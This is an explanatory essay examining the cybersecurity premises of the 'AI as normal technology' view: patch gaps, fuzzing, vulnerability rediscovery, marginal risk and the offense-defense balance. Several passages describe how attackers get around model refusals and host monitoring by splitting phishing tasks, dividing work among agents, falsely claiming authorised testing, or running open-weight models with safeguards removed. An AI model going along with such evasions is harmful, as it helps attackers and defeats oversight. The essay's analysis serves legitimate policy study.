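# Cybersecurity in the "AI as normal technology" view: its premises and how they have held up

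## What the normal-technology view is, and the security terms it relies on

The "AI as normal technology" view holds that artificial intelligence is, like electricity and the internet, a powerful general-purpose technology that people and institutions can keep under control. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton University, set out the view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. They were arguing against what they saw as the dominant picture of AI, as something like a separate species that is highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. Part of their case concerns cybersecurity, where they expect AI that finds software flaws to help defenders more than attackers.

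When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI normal, they are describing today's AI as a tool. They also predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, even when it is far more capable. They recommend a policy of treating it as a tool and keeping control of it by ordinary means, without drastic intervention or a technical breakthrough. They mean the prediction as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They leave military AI out of their analysis, which matters for cybersecurity because states are among the most capable attackers.

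*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later guide to the essay by the same two authors, says the view is as much a prescription as a prediction, since much depends on what people choose to do. That makes the view hard to test, because if a wave of AI-assisted attacks succeeded, a supporter could always answer that institutions had failed to take the advice.

### From invention to diffusion

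The prediction depends on separating four stages. *Invention* is developing new AI methods, such as large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Innovation* is turning those methods into products. *Adoption* is a person, team or firm deciding to use a product. *Diffusion* is the wider social process by which use spreads, and it may require firms to reorganise and laws to change. Each stage has its own limits on its speed, so a sudden advance in methods does not remove the delays in later stages.

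Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades, and their main historical case is the electric dynamo. Drawing on the economic historian Paul David, they note that electricity hardly showed in the productivity figures for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners who electrified gained little until they redesigned the whole factory around the production line, which meant hiring and training workers differently.

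The lag can be longer where mistakes have serious consequences. The essay draws on a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most used simple statistical techniques that were decades old. Such caution is reasonable. A sepsis prediction tool from the company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

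Narayanan and Kapoor accept that software, unlike a dynamo, reaches everybody at once, but they measure adoption by how much people use it. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. The guide reports that almost a year after ChatGPT gained its "thinking" models, less than 1% of users used them on any given day. These figures are old now, but much higher ones would not undermine the argument, which is about the time organisations need to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that change to stay slow even if capabilities advance rapidly.

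### Resilience and nonproliferation

If AI's effects arise mainly where people use it, policy can act there too. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer an approach they call *resilience*, the capacity of a system to withstand harm, recover and adapt. They take the idea from Marchant and Stevens, two scholars who compared ways of governing new technologies. Risk analysis and precaution require working out the dangers before deployment, which is hard with AI, and liability requires showing afterwards what caused the harm, which is often hard as well. A resilience policy means acting in advance to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can foresee in detail, for instance by building early-warning systems or giving software developers a reason to use AI in defence.

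The rival approach, *nonproliferation*, tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI. Its policies include export controls on hardware, licences for building models, and bans on *open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such limits can hold, because the know-how is already widespread and the cost of training keeps falling. They also think the limits make societies brittle. A country that relies on keeping AI in a few hands has few other defences when somebody leaks or steals a model. And where many products depend on the same few models, one weakness exposes them all, as when worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

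They acknowledge that some resilience measures, including open model releases, would make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one ever appeared, so they recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course. Developers also cannot take back an open release. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model and run copies that nobody monitors. In August 2026 the institute put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). It treats the lag as preparation time for defenders. On that view, restricting models and building resilience are less opposed than they seem, because holding a model back can give defenders a few months to make systems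 more resilient, though they may not use that time.

### The life of a vulnerability

A flaw in Log4j illustrates what those months are for. Log4j is free software, written in the Java programming language, that logs user activity on computers. Insurance Journal (2022) described it as the work of a handful of volunteers under the Apache Software Foundation. But the Cyber Safety Review Board, the US government panel that investigated the flaw, noted that developers had built Log4j into millions of systems. A feature added in 2013 introduced a mistake: an attacker could slip a line of text into the log that made the computer fetch and run the attacker's own code. A flaw that an attacker could use in this way is a *vulnerability*, and a working method of using it is an *exploit*.

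For eight years no one reported the mistake. People find such flaws by reading code, or with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Until the software's maker learns of a vulnerability, it is a *zero-day*, and whoever has found it can attack with it, sell it or report it. Attackers and defenders can both use the finding, and a few days' head start can decide who benefits. In this case, a researcher at the Chinese company Alibaba notified the Apache foundation on 24 November 2021, which the review board praised as good disclosure practice, according to CBS News. Chinese media reported that the government punished Alibaba for not telling state officials sooner, and the board worried that China's disclosure policy could give state hackers an early look at unfixed flaws.

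Researchers who report a flaw privately often set a deadline so that the maker cannot put off fixing it. Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, gives the maker 90 days before publishing the details. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, users get another 30 days to install the fix (Willis, 2025). The team's public list, *Reporting Transparency*, shows that the 90-day rule was still in force in November 2026.

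Log4j's maintainers took two weeks to write and release a fix, or *patch*, which is quick for volunteers. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75 by 22 May. Several maintainers asked the company to slow down, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*.

An *n-day* is a vulnerability that has been disclosed but not yet patched everywhere. The Log4j flaw became one on 9 December 2021, and attackers made nearly one million attempts to exploit it in the first three days, according to ITPro's *Log4j*. Patching an n-day also reveals the flaw, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new and see what the maker changed. This used to be slow work for specialists. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, an Anthropic study (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), notes that the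 WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and cites a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 n-days took a month or more to exploit.

Users often install patches late or never. The review board called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" and expected unpatched copies to remain in use for a decade or longer, according to The Record's *First Cyber Safety Review Board report*. Two years after the disclosure, the security firm Veracode examined 38,278 applications that used Log4j and found the original flaw in 2.8% of them. In 2025 developers downloaded Log4j nearly 300 million times, and about 13% of those downloads still contained the flaw, according to Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk*. A download is not a running system, so that figure may overstate the danger. Still, a safe version had been available for almost four years, and adoption lagged behind availability, as it did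 on a larger scale with the electric dynamo.

### The patch gap

The *patch gap* is the time between when attackers can exploit a flaw and when the affected systems have the fix. Many people measure it only from when the maker releases a patch. Willis points to an earlier delay, the "upstream patch gap", in which one company has a fix ready but the companies that build its code into their own products have yet to pass it on. When the flaw is in a phone's chip, the phone's owner can wait a long time before there is a fix to install.

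Even well-run systems have a gap between when a flaw is fixed and when users' machines are patched. In Xiao and colleagues' study of Firefox patches, the median wait between the fix and its release to users was 19 days, which they consider fast. Microsoft's automatic update service for companies typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled machines, and it doesn't force a restart until day 11. Industrial control systems and medical devices take longer because many can stop for updates only during fixed maintenance windows.

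Measuring from the release of a patch also leaves out the zero-day period, when attackers can exploit a flaw that has no patch yet, and that omission has become serious. Google's threat analysts track the average time from a patch's release to the first exploitation of the flaw. It had fallen from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day by 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The estimate for 2025 is minus seven days, meaning that exploitation began on average a week before the patch was released. The same figure appears in Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, the yearly summary from Google's incident-response firm Mandiant. A few flaws that attackers used long before anyone noticed can pull the average down. Prompt patching is still worthwhile, but it can't protect systems before a patch exists.

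Exploited flaws are also a leading cause of break-ins. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reported that they overtook stolen passwords and other credentials as the most common way into a network, for the first time in 19 years, in Verizon's yearly study of data breaches. In Mandiant's own investigations, they have been the most common way in for six years running, most recently accounting for 32% of intrusions. AI explains little of this so far. Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to ordinary human and systemic failures.

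### Attackers, defenders and the speed of adoption

The *offense-defense balance* describes whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more. Robert Jervis proposed the idea in international relations in 1978 as a way to judge how likely conflict was. When attackers have the advantage, each side has more reason to strike. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a survey from Georgetown University, cites the rule of thumb that an invading army must be three times the size of the defending one. In cyberspace, by contrast, most scholars seem to think attackers have the advantage, though there is no consensus.

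There is no agreed way to measure the balance between offense and defense. Possible measures include money, damage and inconvenience to users, such as having to remember thirty passwords, but estimates of what an offensive operation costs differ by six orders of magnitude. Lohn doubts that a single balance is worth defining and prefers to ask which way AI will shift it, though that question has no general answer either. In a shorter brief for CSET, Georgetown's technology-policy centre, Lohn writes that defenders can come out ahead if AI does their routine work reliably and they keep pace with newly discovered flaws, but that the advantage is "far from guaranteed". In a 2025 report for the think tank CNAS, Caleb Withers finds that AI has helped defenders in the past and warns that more autonomous models could give attackers the advantage.

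Much then depends on whether attackers or defenders adopt the new tools first. The slow adopters in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay are hospitals and factories, where errors have serious consequences and people have to relearn their jobs. A criminal gang has no regulator and can fail many times as long as it succeeds once, while its target may need approval to wipe a single infected computer. Lohn worries about several cases, including one where both sides have capable AI but the defenders struggle to use it.

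The normal-technology view assumes slow adoption, which may not hold for attackers. Fast adoption by attackers would not by itself refute the view, because Narayanan and Kapoor's guide largely separates the economic argument, which needs slow diffusion, from the safety argument, which rests on people's ability to control AI without first solving how to give it the right aims. But defenders also have to adopt new measures, including patches, and they face all the delays that the essay describes.

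## Before 2025: how automated bug-finding came to help defenders

Between about 1999 and 2004, amateur hackers repeatedly disrupted large parts of the internet. Many released *worms* (programs that copy themselves from one computer to another), such as Code Red, Nimda, Blaster and Sasser. In January 2003, a worm called SQL Slammer exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software and reached nearly every vulnerable machine within about ten minutes, as Healey (2026) recalls in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*. It only looked for more machines to infect, but that produced enough traffic to cripple networks. Healey, who then worked on security at an investment bank, helped cut the bank off from the internet for a week while staff installed a patch that Microsoft had released six months earlier.

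Some attacks took little skill. The ILOVEYOU virus of 2000 arrived by email as a file called LOVE-LETTER-FOR-YOU.TXT.vbs. Windows hid the ".vbs", so the program looked like a text file, as Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) explain in *Taking Stock*, a Harvard study of software flaws. The same year, a teenager known as "mafiaboy" flooded Amazon, eBay and Yahoo with traffic, and the White House responded by holding its first cybersecurity summit. Healey cites Tom Johansmeyer's estimate that the worms cost over $250 billion, in 2025 dollars, between 1999 and 2004.

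Companies and policymakers pressed Microsoft to change. It stopped work on new Windows features for two months while security engineers retrained 8,500 employees to design secure software. In 2004 it released an update to Windows XP that turned on a firewall by default and urged users to accept automatic updates, so that fewer machines depended on their owners to install each patch. Around 2007 operating systems gained stronger protections against *buffer overflows*, in which a program writes more data than the reserved space can hold and overwrites whatever is next to it. Attackers switched to a different type of overflow in response, according to *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a talk on research at the RAND Corporation. Google's Chrome browser, released in 2008, updated itself silently. It also ran web pages in a *sandbox*, a restricted area of the computer, so an attacker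 who had found one flaw usually needed a second one to get out.

Companies also began to offer *bug bounties*, payments to outsiders who report flaws. By 2012 outsiders were reporting more of Chrome's critical flaws than Google's staff were. But Herr and colleagues note that malicious buyers will almost always pay more than the software's maker, sometimes far more.

These changes made worms on the scale of Slammer much rarer, but they didn't end serious attacks. In the mid-2000s professional criminals and intelligence agencies became more active and relied more on deceiving people. Widespread flaws still led to waves of break-ins, including one in which a group linked to China compromised tens of thousands of machines. So much changed at once that nobody can say how much of the improvement came from finding bugs automatically. Healey expects AI to bring back a period like the worm era before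 defences improve again.

### How a fuzzer works

The simplest fuzzers generate their inputs purely at random. Most of these are useless, because the program rejects them at the first check. A *coverage-guided* fuzzer gets further by recording which parts of the code each input reaches. AFL and LibFuzzer, two widely used examples, work roughly like this:

1. A developer supplies a few sample inputs, called seeds, and builds the program with extra code that records every *branch* taken, meaning every point where the program goes one way or another.
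2. The fuzzer picks a seed and changes it at random, for instance by altering, deleting or copying a few characters.
3. It runs the program on the changed input, often more than a thousand times a second.
4. If the input reaches a new branch, the fuzzer keeps it as another seed. Otherwise it throws the input away.
5. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input so that a developer can reproduce the fault. Then it goes back to step 2.

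Step 4 greatly reduces the number of tries needed to find some bugs. Suppose a program crashes only if its input starts with four particular characters, which it checks one at a time. Each character has 256 possible values, so a blind guess at all four succeeds about once in 4.3 billion tries. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps an input that gets the first character right, because that input reaches a new branch, and then works on the second. The fuzzer usually finds all four within thousands of tries.

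Many dangerous errors don't cause a crash. A program may read beyond the end of a piece of memory, leak a password and carry on. Developers therefore add *sanitizers*, which *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Cadar, 2020) describes as checks inserted into the program to expose such errors. Sanitizers catch only the kinds of mistake they were written to detect. The Log4j flaw involved a feature working as designed, not a memory error. On 16 December 2021, a week after the flaw was disclosed, Google published an improvement to its fuzzing tools to catch flaws of that sort.

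*Symbolic execution* calculates which inputs reach a given piece of code instead of guessing them. The tool treats the input as an unknown, x, and records the condition at each branch of the program. If the dangerous code runs only when 3x + 7 = 52, a program called a constraint solver works out that x must be 15. A fuzzer might need billions of guesses to find that value. But the number of paths can double with every branch, so a program with 30 independent branches can have over a billion paths. Many tools therefore combine symbolic execution with fuzzing. In 2014 one of them, Mayhem, found nearly 14,000 vulnerabilities in Debian, a version of Linux, of which about 250 were new, according to Healey. Mayhem later won a US government contest for autonomous hacking systems.

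### OSS-Fuzz

In December 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously runs fuzzers on open-source software that many other products depend on. After five months it was testing 47 projects with 10 trillion inputs a day. It had found over 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017). The potential vulnerabilities included 33 in the office suite LibreOffice and 17 in FFmpeg, which many applications use to play video.

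By August 2023, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* project page, the service had helped developers find and fix over 10,000 vulnerabilities and 36,000 bugs across 1,000 projects. By May 2025 the reported totals had risen to 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs. That works out at about 125 vulnerabilities a month until August 2023 and 140 a month afterwards. The rate would have fallen if the service were only working through a fixed set of flaws in unchanging code, but developers keep writing new code, and the fuzzers have been reaching more of the old code.

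A fuzzer can't test a software library directly. Someone first has to write a *harness*, a small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the library's functions, and the fuzzer can't test code that no harness reaches. In 2023 Google started using language models to write harnesses, which ordinary fuzzers then ran. In November 2024 it announced that this work had found 26 new vulnerabilities. One was in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and had probably been there for two decades. OSS-Fuzz had been testing OpenSSL for years, but Google said the existing human-written harnesses could not have found the flaw.

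### Why defenders may gain more

Attackers can run fuzzers too, but access to source code can give defenders an advantage. A company that sells closed software can build coverage tracking and sanitizers into its own tests, while an attacker who has only the finished program must work more slowly. That advantage largely disappears for open-source software, where anyone can read the code and download the fuzzer.

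Developers can also test code before they release it. The Chrome team runs its fuzzing system, ClusterFuzz, on development versions that change nightly or weekly. The system files its own bug reports and rates their severity, with only a cursory human check, according to Herr and colleagues. A flaw that developers fix before release never reaches ordinary users, so attackers have no patch gap to exploit. This seems to be the defenders' strongest advantage because it doesn't depend on users installing anything, but it doesn't help with the old code already running in hospitals and factories.

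An attacker who finds a flaw in released software gains a way into some systems for a time, but the maker can release one fix that protects everyone who installs it. Many users may keep running the old version for years, though, as the Log4j downloads showed.

However, an attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to worry about all of them. Lohn lists this among nine asymmetries that favour attackers, alongside nine that favour defenders. One that favours defenders is that an attacker must get through every layer of defence, so a single flaw is often not enough. Good layering makes the remaining flaws less dangerous, but their number still matters.

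### How many flaws remain

The security expert Dan Geer asked whether you can count a program's vulnerabilities the way you might count frogs in a pond. Finding and fixing flaws will eventually leave attackers with little to use if the number is small, but removing a few hardly matters if there are too many to count. MTS's *Cybersecurity after Mythos* (2026) describes this as a long-standing argument that AI may reopen.

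Suppose, for example, that all the flaws in a program are equally hard to find, that an attacker has found ten, and that a defender working independently finds and fixes 50. If the program has 100 flaws, the defender will probably have removed about five of the attacker's ten. If it has a million, the chance that the defender has removed even one of them is about one in 2,000.

Biologists estimate the size of a frog population by marking the frogs they catch, releasing them, and seeing how many marked frogs turn up in a second catch. The equivalent measure for software is *rediscovery*, or how often two parties independently find the same flaw. Two studies in 2017 reached very different estimates of it.

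In the full RAND study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) analyzed a private research group's data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. They found that outsiders typically discovered and disclosed 0.9% of the underlying flaws within 90 days and 5.8% within a year. Over the whole 14 years, outsiders disclosed 40%. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average, though a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half.

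Herr and colleagues examined 2,679 mostly serious flaws in open-source software and found that 12.7% had been reported by two different parties. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 21.9% for the Android operating system and only 3.5% for OpenSSL, though the OpenSSL figure represents just two flaws out of 57. These are corrected figures. Soon after first publishing the study, Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, acknowledged two mistakes. Some of the Chrome duplicates were ClusterFuzz reporting the same flaw twice, and the correction lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

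Much of the disagreement comes from what the two teams counted. The RAND data came from people who wanted working exploits, and Ablon and Bogart think it resembles what a sophisticated state might hold. They measured how often the public found a flaw in that private collection. Herr and colleagues counted repeat reports to the software's developers, often from people using similar tools. They could observe a second report only until the developer released a patch, so they suspect their rates are too low. They also point out that RAND had complete dates for only about 127 exploits and did not publish the data. The gap is still large, since the rediscovery rate for Android had already reached 20% within three months of the first report.

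The RAND figure may be the better guide to how far public bug-finding deprives a state of flaws it could exploit, and the Harvard figures to how often ordinary researchers and criminals find the same flaws. Neither shows how many flaws there are in total. Ablon and Bogart observe that a small overlap could mean that flaws are plentiful or that each is very hard to find. The overlap also depends on the methods used, since fuzzing often finds different flaws from those that people find by reading code. If attackers and defenders came to use the same AI models, they would probably find more of the same flaws, and each fix would then be more likely to remove one that attackers had found.

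*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems (2023)* uses the theory of computation to argue that the number may be practically unlimited. If so, organisations would do more good by spending money on fast patching and resilient systems than on trying to find every flaw. But some flaws are harder to find than others, contrary to the assumption in the example above.

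In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured how much harder each new flaw is to find than the last. They ran the bug-finding tools AFL and LibFuzzer on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They then rescaled the recorded times to estimate what more machines would have achieved if they shared every discovery instantly. Finding the same flaws in half the time took twice as many machines, so 512 machines would need less than a minute to find flaws that had taken one machine nearly six hours. But finding each additional flaw in the same period required multiplying the number of machines, perhaps by two.

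Böhme and Falk explain their results by supposing that a few flaws are easy to trigger and a great many are extremely hard. Ranked from easiest to hardest, each flaw is roughly half as likely to be triggered as the one before. If a random input has probability p of triggering a flaw, the chance that n inputs trigger it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which is close to zero while n is much smaller than 1/p and close to one when n is much larger. On this assumption, doubling the number of inputs makes it likely that about one more flaw will be found.

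Suppose the program in the illustrative example has an endless supply of flaws that follow this pattern. A defender who runs a million random inputs will find and fix about 20. An attacker who then runs another million will find, on average, one more, which may be all the attacker needs. Finding ten more would take about a billion inputs. So defenders can gain a great deal from going first even if they never run out of flaws to fix, provided that the number of inputs needed to find the next flaw rises steeply.

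The pattern also hurts defenders who have done nothing. In software that nobody has fuzzed, most of the flaws a fuzzer can find take little effort to find, and an attacker can do so as easily as the maker could. Once someone has found a flaw, others can find it again with little effort until it is fixed.

Böhme and Falk's results apply to repeated use of the same kind of fuzzer. A better tool changes how likely each flaw is to turn up, and flaws that were out of reach can become easy to find, as the old OpenSSL flaw did once a language model had written a new harness. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* accepts that the number of flaws is finite but argues that the industry is far from finding them all, because each advance in tools exposes a new set of hard ones. AISLE sells AI bug-finding and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the steady rate of discoveries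 by OSS-Fuzz is consistent with it. A defender's head start may therefore last only until the next big improvement in tools, and whoever gets that improvement first will have the easy finds. Whether language models that search for flaws themselves follow the same cost curve as fuzzers is a separate question.

### The marginal-risk test

Narayanan and Kapoor took a position on automated bug-finding before they wrote their essay. In February 2024, they and 23 co-authors published *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), a paper on open-weight models. It proposes judging such models by their *marginal risk*, meaning the danger they add beyond what closed models or older technology already make possible. For instance, a model that explains how a dangerous virus works adds little risk if the same explanation is on Wikipedia.

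The test has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, and then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. Next the analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse, they judged six of them incomplete. They said these six studies were insufficient to show that open models had increased the danger, though not necessarily wrong.

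They then assessed the risk from automated vulnerability detection themselves. Hackers and states already had fuzzers and other free tools for finding flaws, so the existing risk was considerable. Defenders had the same tools, along with bug bounties and layered security. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search for flaws with open models. Sellers on the dark web claimed their tools could do this, but it was unclear whether those tools used open models. Closed models were not obviously safer, because a developer's request to find flaws in code looks much like an attacker's. On the defensive side, language models were already extending the reach of OSS-Fuzz. Defenders could also use AI to watch their own systems for signs of attack, which outsiders can't do as well.

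Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time. Using the same test, they judged that open image generators did add considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people, because the harm was well documented and defences were weak. The cybersecurity finding covers only the search for flaws, and they say that writing malicious software needs a separate analysis. The finding also relies partly on an absence of evidence in early 2024, when open models were much less capable than they are now.

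In reaching their finding, the authors assume that defenders will continue to have better access than attackers to the best tools for finding vulnerabilities, that defenders will invest in using them, and that the offense-defense balance will not change dramatically as models improve. The first assumption requires more than symmetric access, in which both sides have equally capable AI at about the same time. An open-weight release gives everyone the same model on the same day, so any lead defenders have must come from somewhere else, such as earlier access to a better closed model or a head start in fixing their own code.

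## April 2025: the cyber argument in the original essay

Narayanan and Kapoor do not set out their cybersecurity argument in one place. In the essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published, it is spread over a discussion of research speed in Part I, two discussions of misuse and defence in Part III, and the case against nonproliferation in Part IV. Together these passages contain five premises, though the authors don't number them:

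1. Part III, on misuse: an AI model usually cannot tell a harmful use from a harmless one, so the main defences must lie downstream, where an attack lands.
2. Part III, on misuse: those defences will often resemble existing ones, adapted and strengthened for attacks that use AI.
3. Part III, on defence: giving defenders powerful AI often helps them more than attackers, because they can search their own systems for flaws and fix them first.
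4. Part IV, with one step from Part III: restricting models is infeasible, deprives defenders of useful tools and creates single points of failure.
5. Part I, on research speed: benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, so the speed of progress in AI methods is not directly relevant to its effects.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should strengthen defences and help defenders use AI instead of limiting who can have powerful models. This conclusion depends most on premise 3.

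### The phishing example

*Phishing* means tricking people, usually by email, into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. In the essay's example, an attacker uses AI against the staff of a large company. The attacker scans social media for people who have posted personal details, has a model write each of them a tailored message, and uses the passwords they give away to enter their accounts. No single task here is malicious. The harm comes from combining them, which the attacker's own code does outside the model. The model therefore has no information about whether a persuasive email it is asked to write is for marketing or for phishing.

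The example comes from an earlier post, *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024). In their own small tests, the authors had found that language models could write convincing phishing emails from public information about the target. But such an email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the attacker never shows to the model. A model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

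Developers could give the model more context, such as access to the user's personal data, so it could judge the user's intent. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this because it breaks the principle of *least privilege*, under which a person or program gets only the access that a task requires. This access would also give attackers another way to steal the data.

Narayanan and Kapoor see some value in model-level safeguards. They accept that training a model to refuse harmful requests slows down casual attackers, and their 2024 post makes an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), a reply to that post, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, a position that differs from theirs in degree.

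The 2024 post also favours monitoring by the company that hosts a model. An analyst who can review hundreds of requests from one account, and perhaps the attack that followed, has much more evidence than a model judging a single request. This defence operates at the host, rather than inside the model or at the target of the attack. It does not work if an attacker downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately.

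The premise can hold even if AI becomes very capable, since a brilliant model can still lack the relevant facts. But it is weaker if an AI *agent*, a system that carries out a long task by itself, puts the steps together. An agent might collect the profiles, write the messages and log in with the stolen passwords. It would then have information about the whole attack and better grounds to refuse. The attacker could still divide the work among several agents, or claim to be testing the company's security with permission, so more autonomous AI doesn't overturn the premise.

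Even if developers built models that reliably refused to help attackers, organisations would still need downstream defences against people using other models or no model at all. This premise does not depend on how fast anyone adopts AI, but downstream defences protect only the organisations that install them.

### Strengthening existing defences

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend defending against phishing with email filters, browser protection against malicious websites, operating systems that block unauthorised access, and staff training. None of these measures acts on the AI that wrote the phishing message. They also recommend strengthening existing programmes for finding software vulnerabilities.

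Phishing fits the essay's argument well. Blocking known malicious web addresses works equally well however convincing the email is. Employees who look for clumsy wording will catch fewer phishing emails as AI writes better, but the other defences remain. The premise can hold even if AI makes attacks more numerous and more skilful, as long as they still have to pass through an inbox, a browser or an unpatched server that somebody can protect.

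The forecasting group AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes AI quickly becoming superintelligent, thinks the comparison does not hold for much more capable AI. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) repeats the writer James Mickens's joke that a good password will probably protect you from ordinary criminals, but nothing will protect you from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. The group argues that a hostile superintelligence would remove three conditions that ordinary security relies on: defenders know which parts of their systems they can trust, attackers spend less on any one victim than a state could, and hackers never fully escape the law.

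The point about spending could matter long before then. Criminal gangs rarely have reason to spend weeks breaking into one small firm, but AI could greatly reduce the work involved. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that many organisations have invested little in security because they assumed they weren't worth attacking. These organisations could face more determined intruders even without superintelligence.

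If AI produced attacks that existing defences couldn't be adapted to handle, downstream protection might still be the right approach. But defenders would have to invent new defences, and decades of experience with mail filters and patching would help them less.

### Why defenders might gain more

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defenders have an advantage because they can "systematically probe their own systems" and repair what they find. They cite Google's use of language models in fuzzing as an example, and also mention AI that analyses threats and monitors the parts of a system exposed to attack. They offer no overall measurement of this advantage. In Part III they say that giving defenders AI "often" shifts the balance in their favour, and in Part IV that advances in automated vulnerability detection "tend to" favour defenders.

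The weaker wording is easier to defend. Lohn's survey, published the same month as the essay, lists forty-four ways AI might affect the offense-defense balance and the character of cyber conflict, and they don't all favor the same side. In his brief for CSET, he suggests that defenders could gain more from AI because they can impose delays and friction on an intruder. Unlike finding flaws first, this advantage would help even a company that had missed some.

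The premise requires defenders to have at least as much access to capable models as attackers do. Defenders who get a model a month after attackers can still probe their own systems, but they may be looking for flaws that someone has already exploited. In the 2024 post, Narayanan and Kapoor write that the security community has generally concluded that it is better for everyone to have offensive tools than for only attackers to have them. This comparison leaves out a third possibility, that only defenders have the tools for a time.

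Defenders must also use the tools. Narayanan and Kapoor include incentives for software developers and other defenders to adopt AI in their resilience policies, so they don't assume that defenders will keep up unaided. But they don't say how strong the incentives would have to be, or what would protect people until the incentives worked.

Those gaps matter because the benefit arrives only after someone has written a fix and users have installed it. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a consultation of US experts, describes AI that can find flaws, generate exploits and help with repairs. It also warns that incentives often work against long-term resilience. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts opportunities for attackers in the short term and an advantage for defenders in the long term. If that is right, premise 3 could be true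 over a decade but false in the months after a powerful new model appears.

### The case against restricting models

Narayanan and Kapoor's first objection to nonproliferation is that it is hard to enforce. They argue that the know-how is widespread, training costs are falling, and malicious actors can ignore a licensing rule. Some people propose monitoring the data centres where companies train models, but cheaper training makes this harder because there are more places to watch. Governments would need increasingly draconian rules and unprecedented international cooperation. Even the cost of training a leading model, they add, is insignificant for a state or a wealthy organisation.

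This objection assumes that others will soon catch up with the leading developers. The faster they do, the less a restriction achieves. If a few companies stayed years ahead because nobody else had enough computing power, restricting those companies would be much more practical. Rapid progress could lead to either result, depending on how quickly it spreads.

The second objection, from Part III, is that if developers train models to be useless at finding bugs in critical software, defenders lose a tool, while motivated attackers can train their own. This is a persuasive argument against removing the ability from every model, but it is less persuasive against keeping the ability and giving the model to selected defenders first, an option the essay doesn't discuss. A later restatement, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, accepts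 that extra time could shift the balance toward defenders, but expects nonproliferation to give them a few months at most.

Their third objection concerns single points of failure. Besides leaked models and flaws shared by many products, they worry that concentrating expertise in a few companies would leave only those companies' researchers with the deep access that safety research needs. They also describe nonproliferation as a mindset that affects how engineers design AI, such as by making a model "forget" skills that have both good and bad uses, preventing other developers from adapting it, or letting it read a user's search history to judge intent. They believe such measures, with limited exceptions, make AI riskier in the long run, partly by encouraging developers to give AI systems more autonomy and access.

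The AI Futures Project calls the essay's portrayal of nonproliferation a strawman. It says it doesn't want to ban open models while leaving large companies alone, and that most real proposals would regulate companies or take the form of treaties, such as an agreement between the United States and China to slow down. But Narayanan and Kapoor define nonproliferation much more broadly than bans on open models, and their notes cite proposals by US senators, so they are criticizing a real policy. Their objections to licences and bans still don't settle whether a treaty could work.

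The group also doubts that spreading AI beyond anyone's control makes it easier to respond to a shock. It asks whether a government could tighten sanctions on terrorists more easily with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The argument has some merit, since a company that hosts a model can suspend an attacker's account, though this no longer works once someone steals the model.

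### "Unless this offense-defense balance changes"

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that automated vulnerability detection tends to favour defenders, and that trying to restrict its spread would be counterproductive unless "this offense-defense balance changes". Their opposition to restriction in cybersecurity therefore depends on premise 3. If attackers came to gain more from these tools than defenders, limiting access to them might reduce harm.

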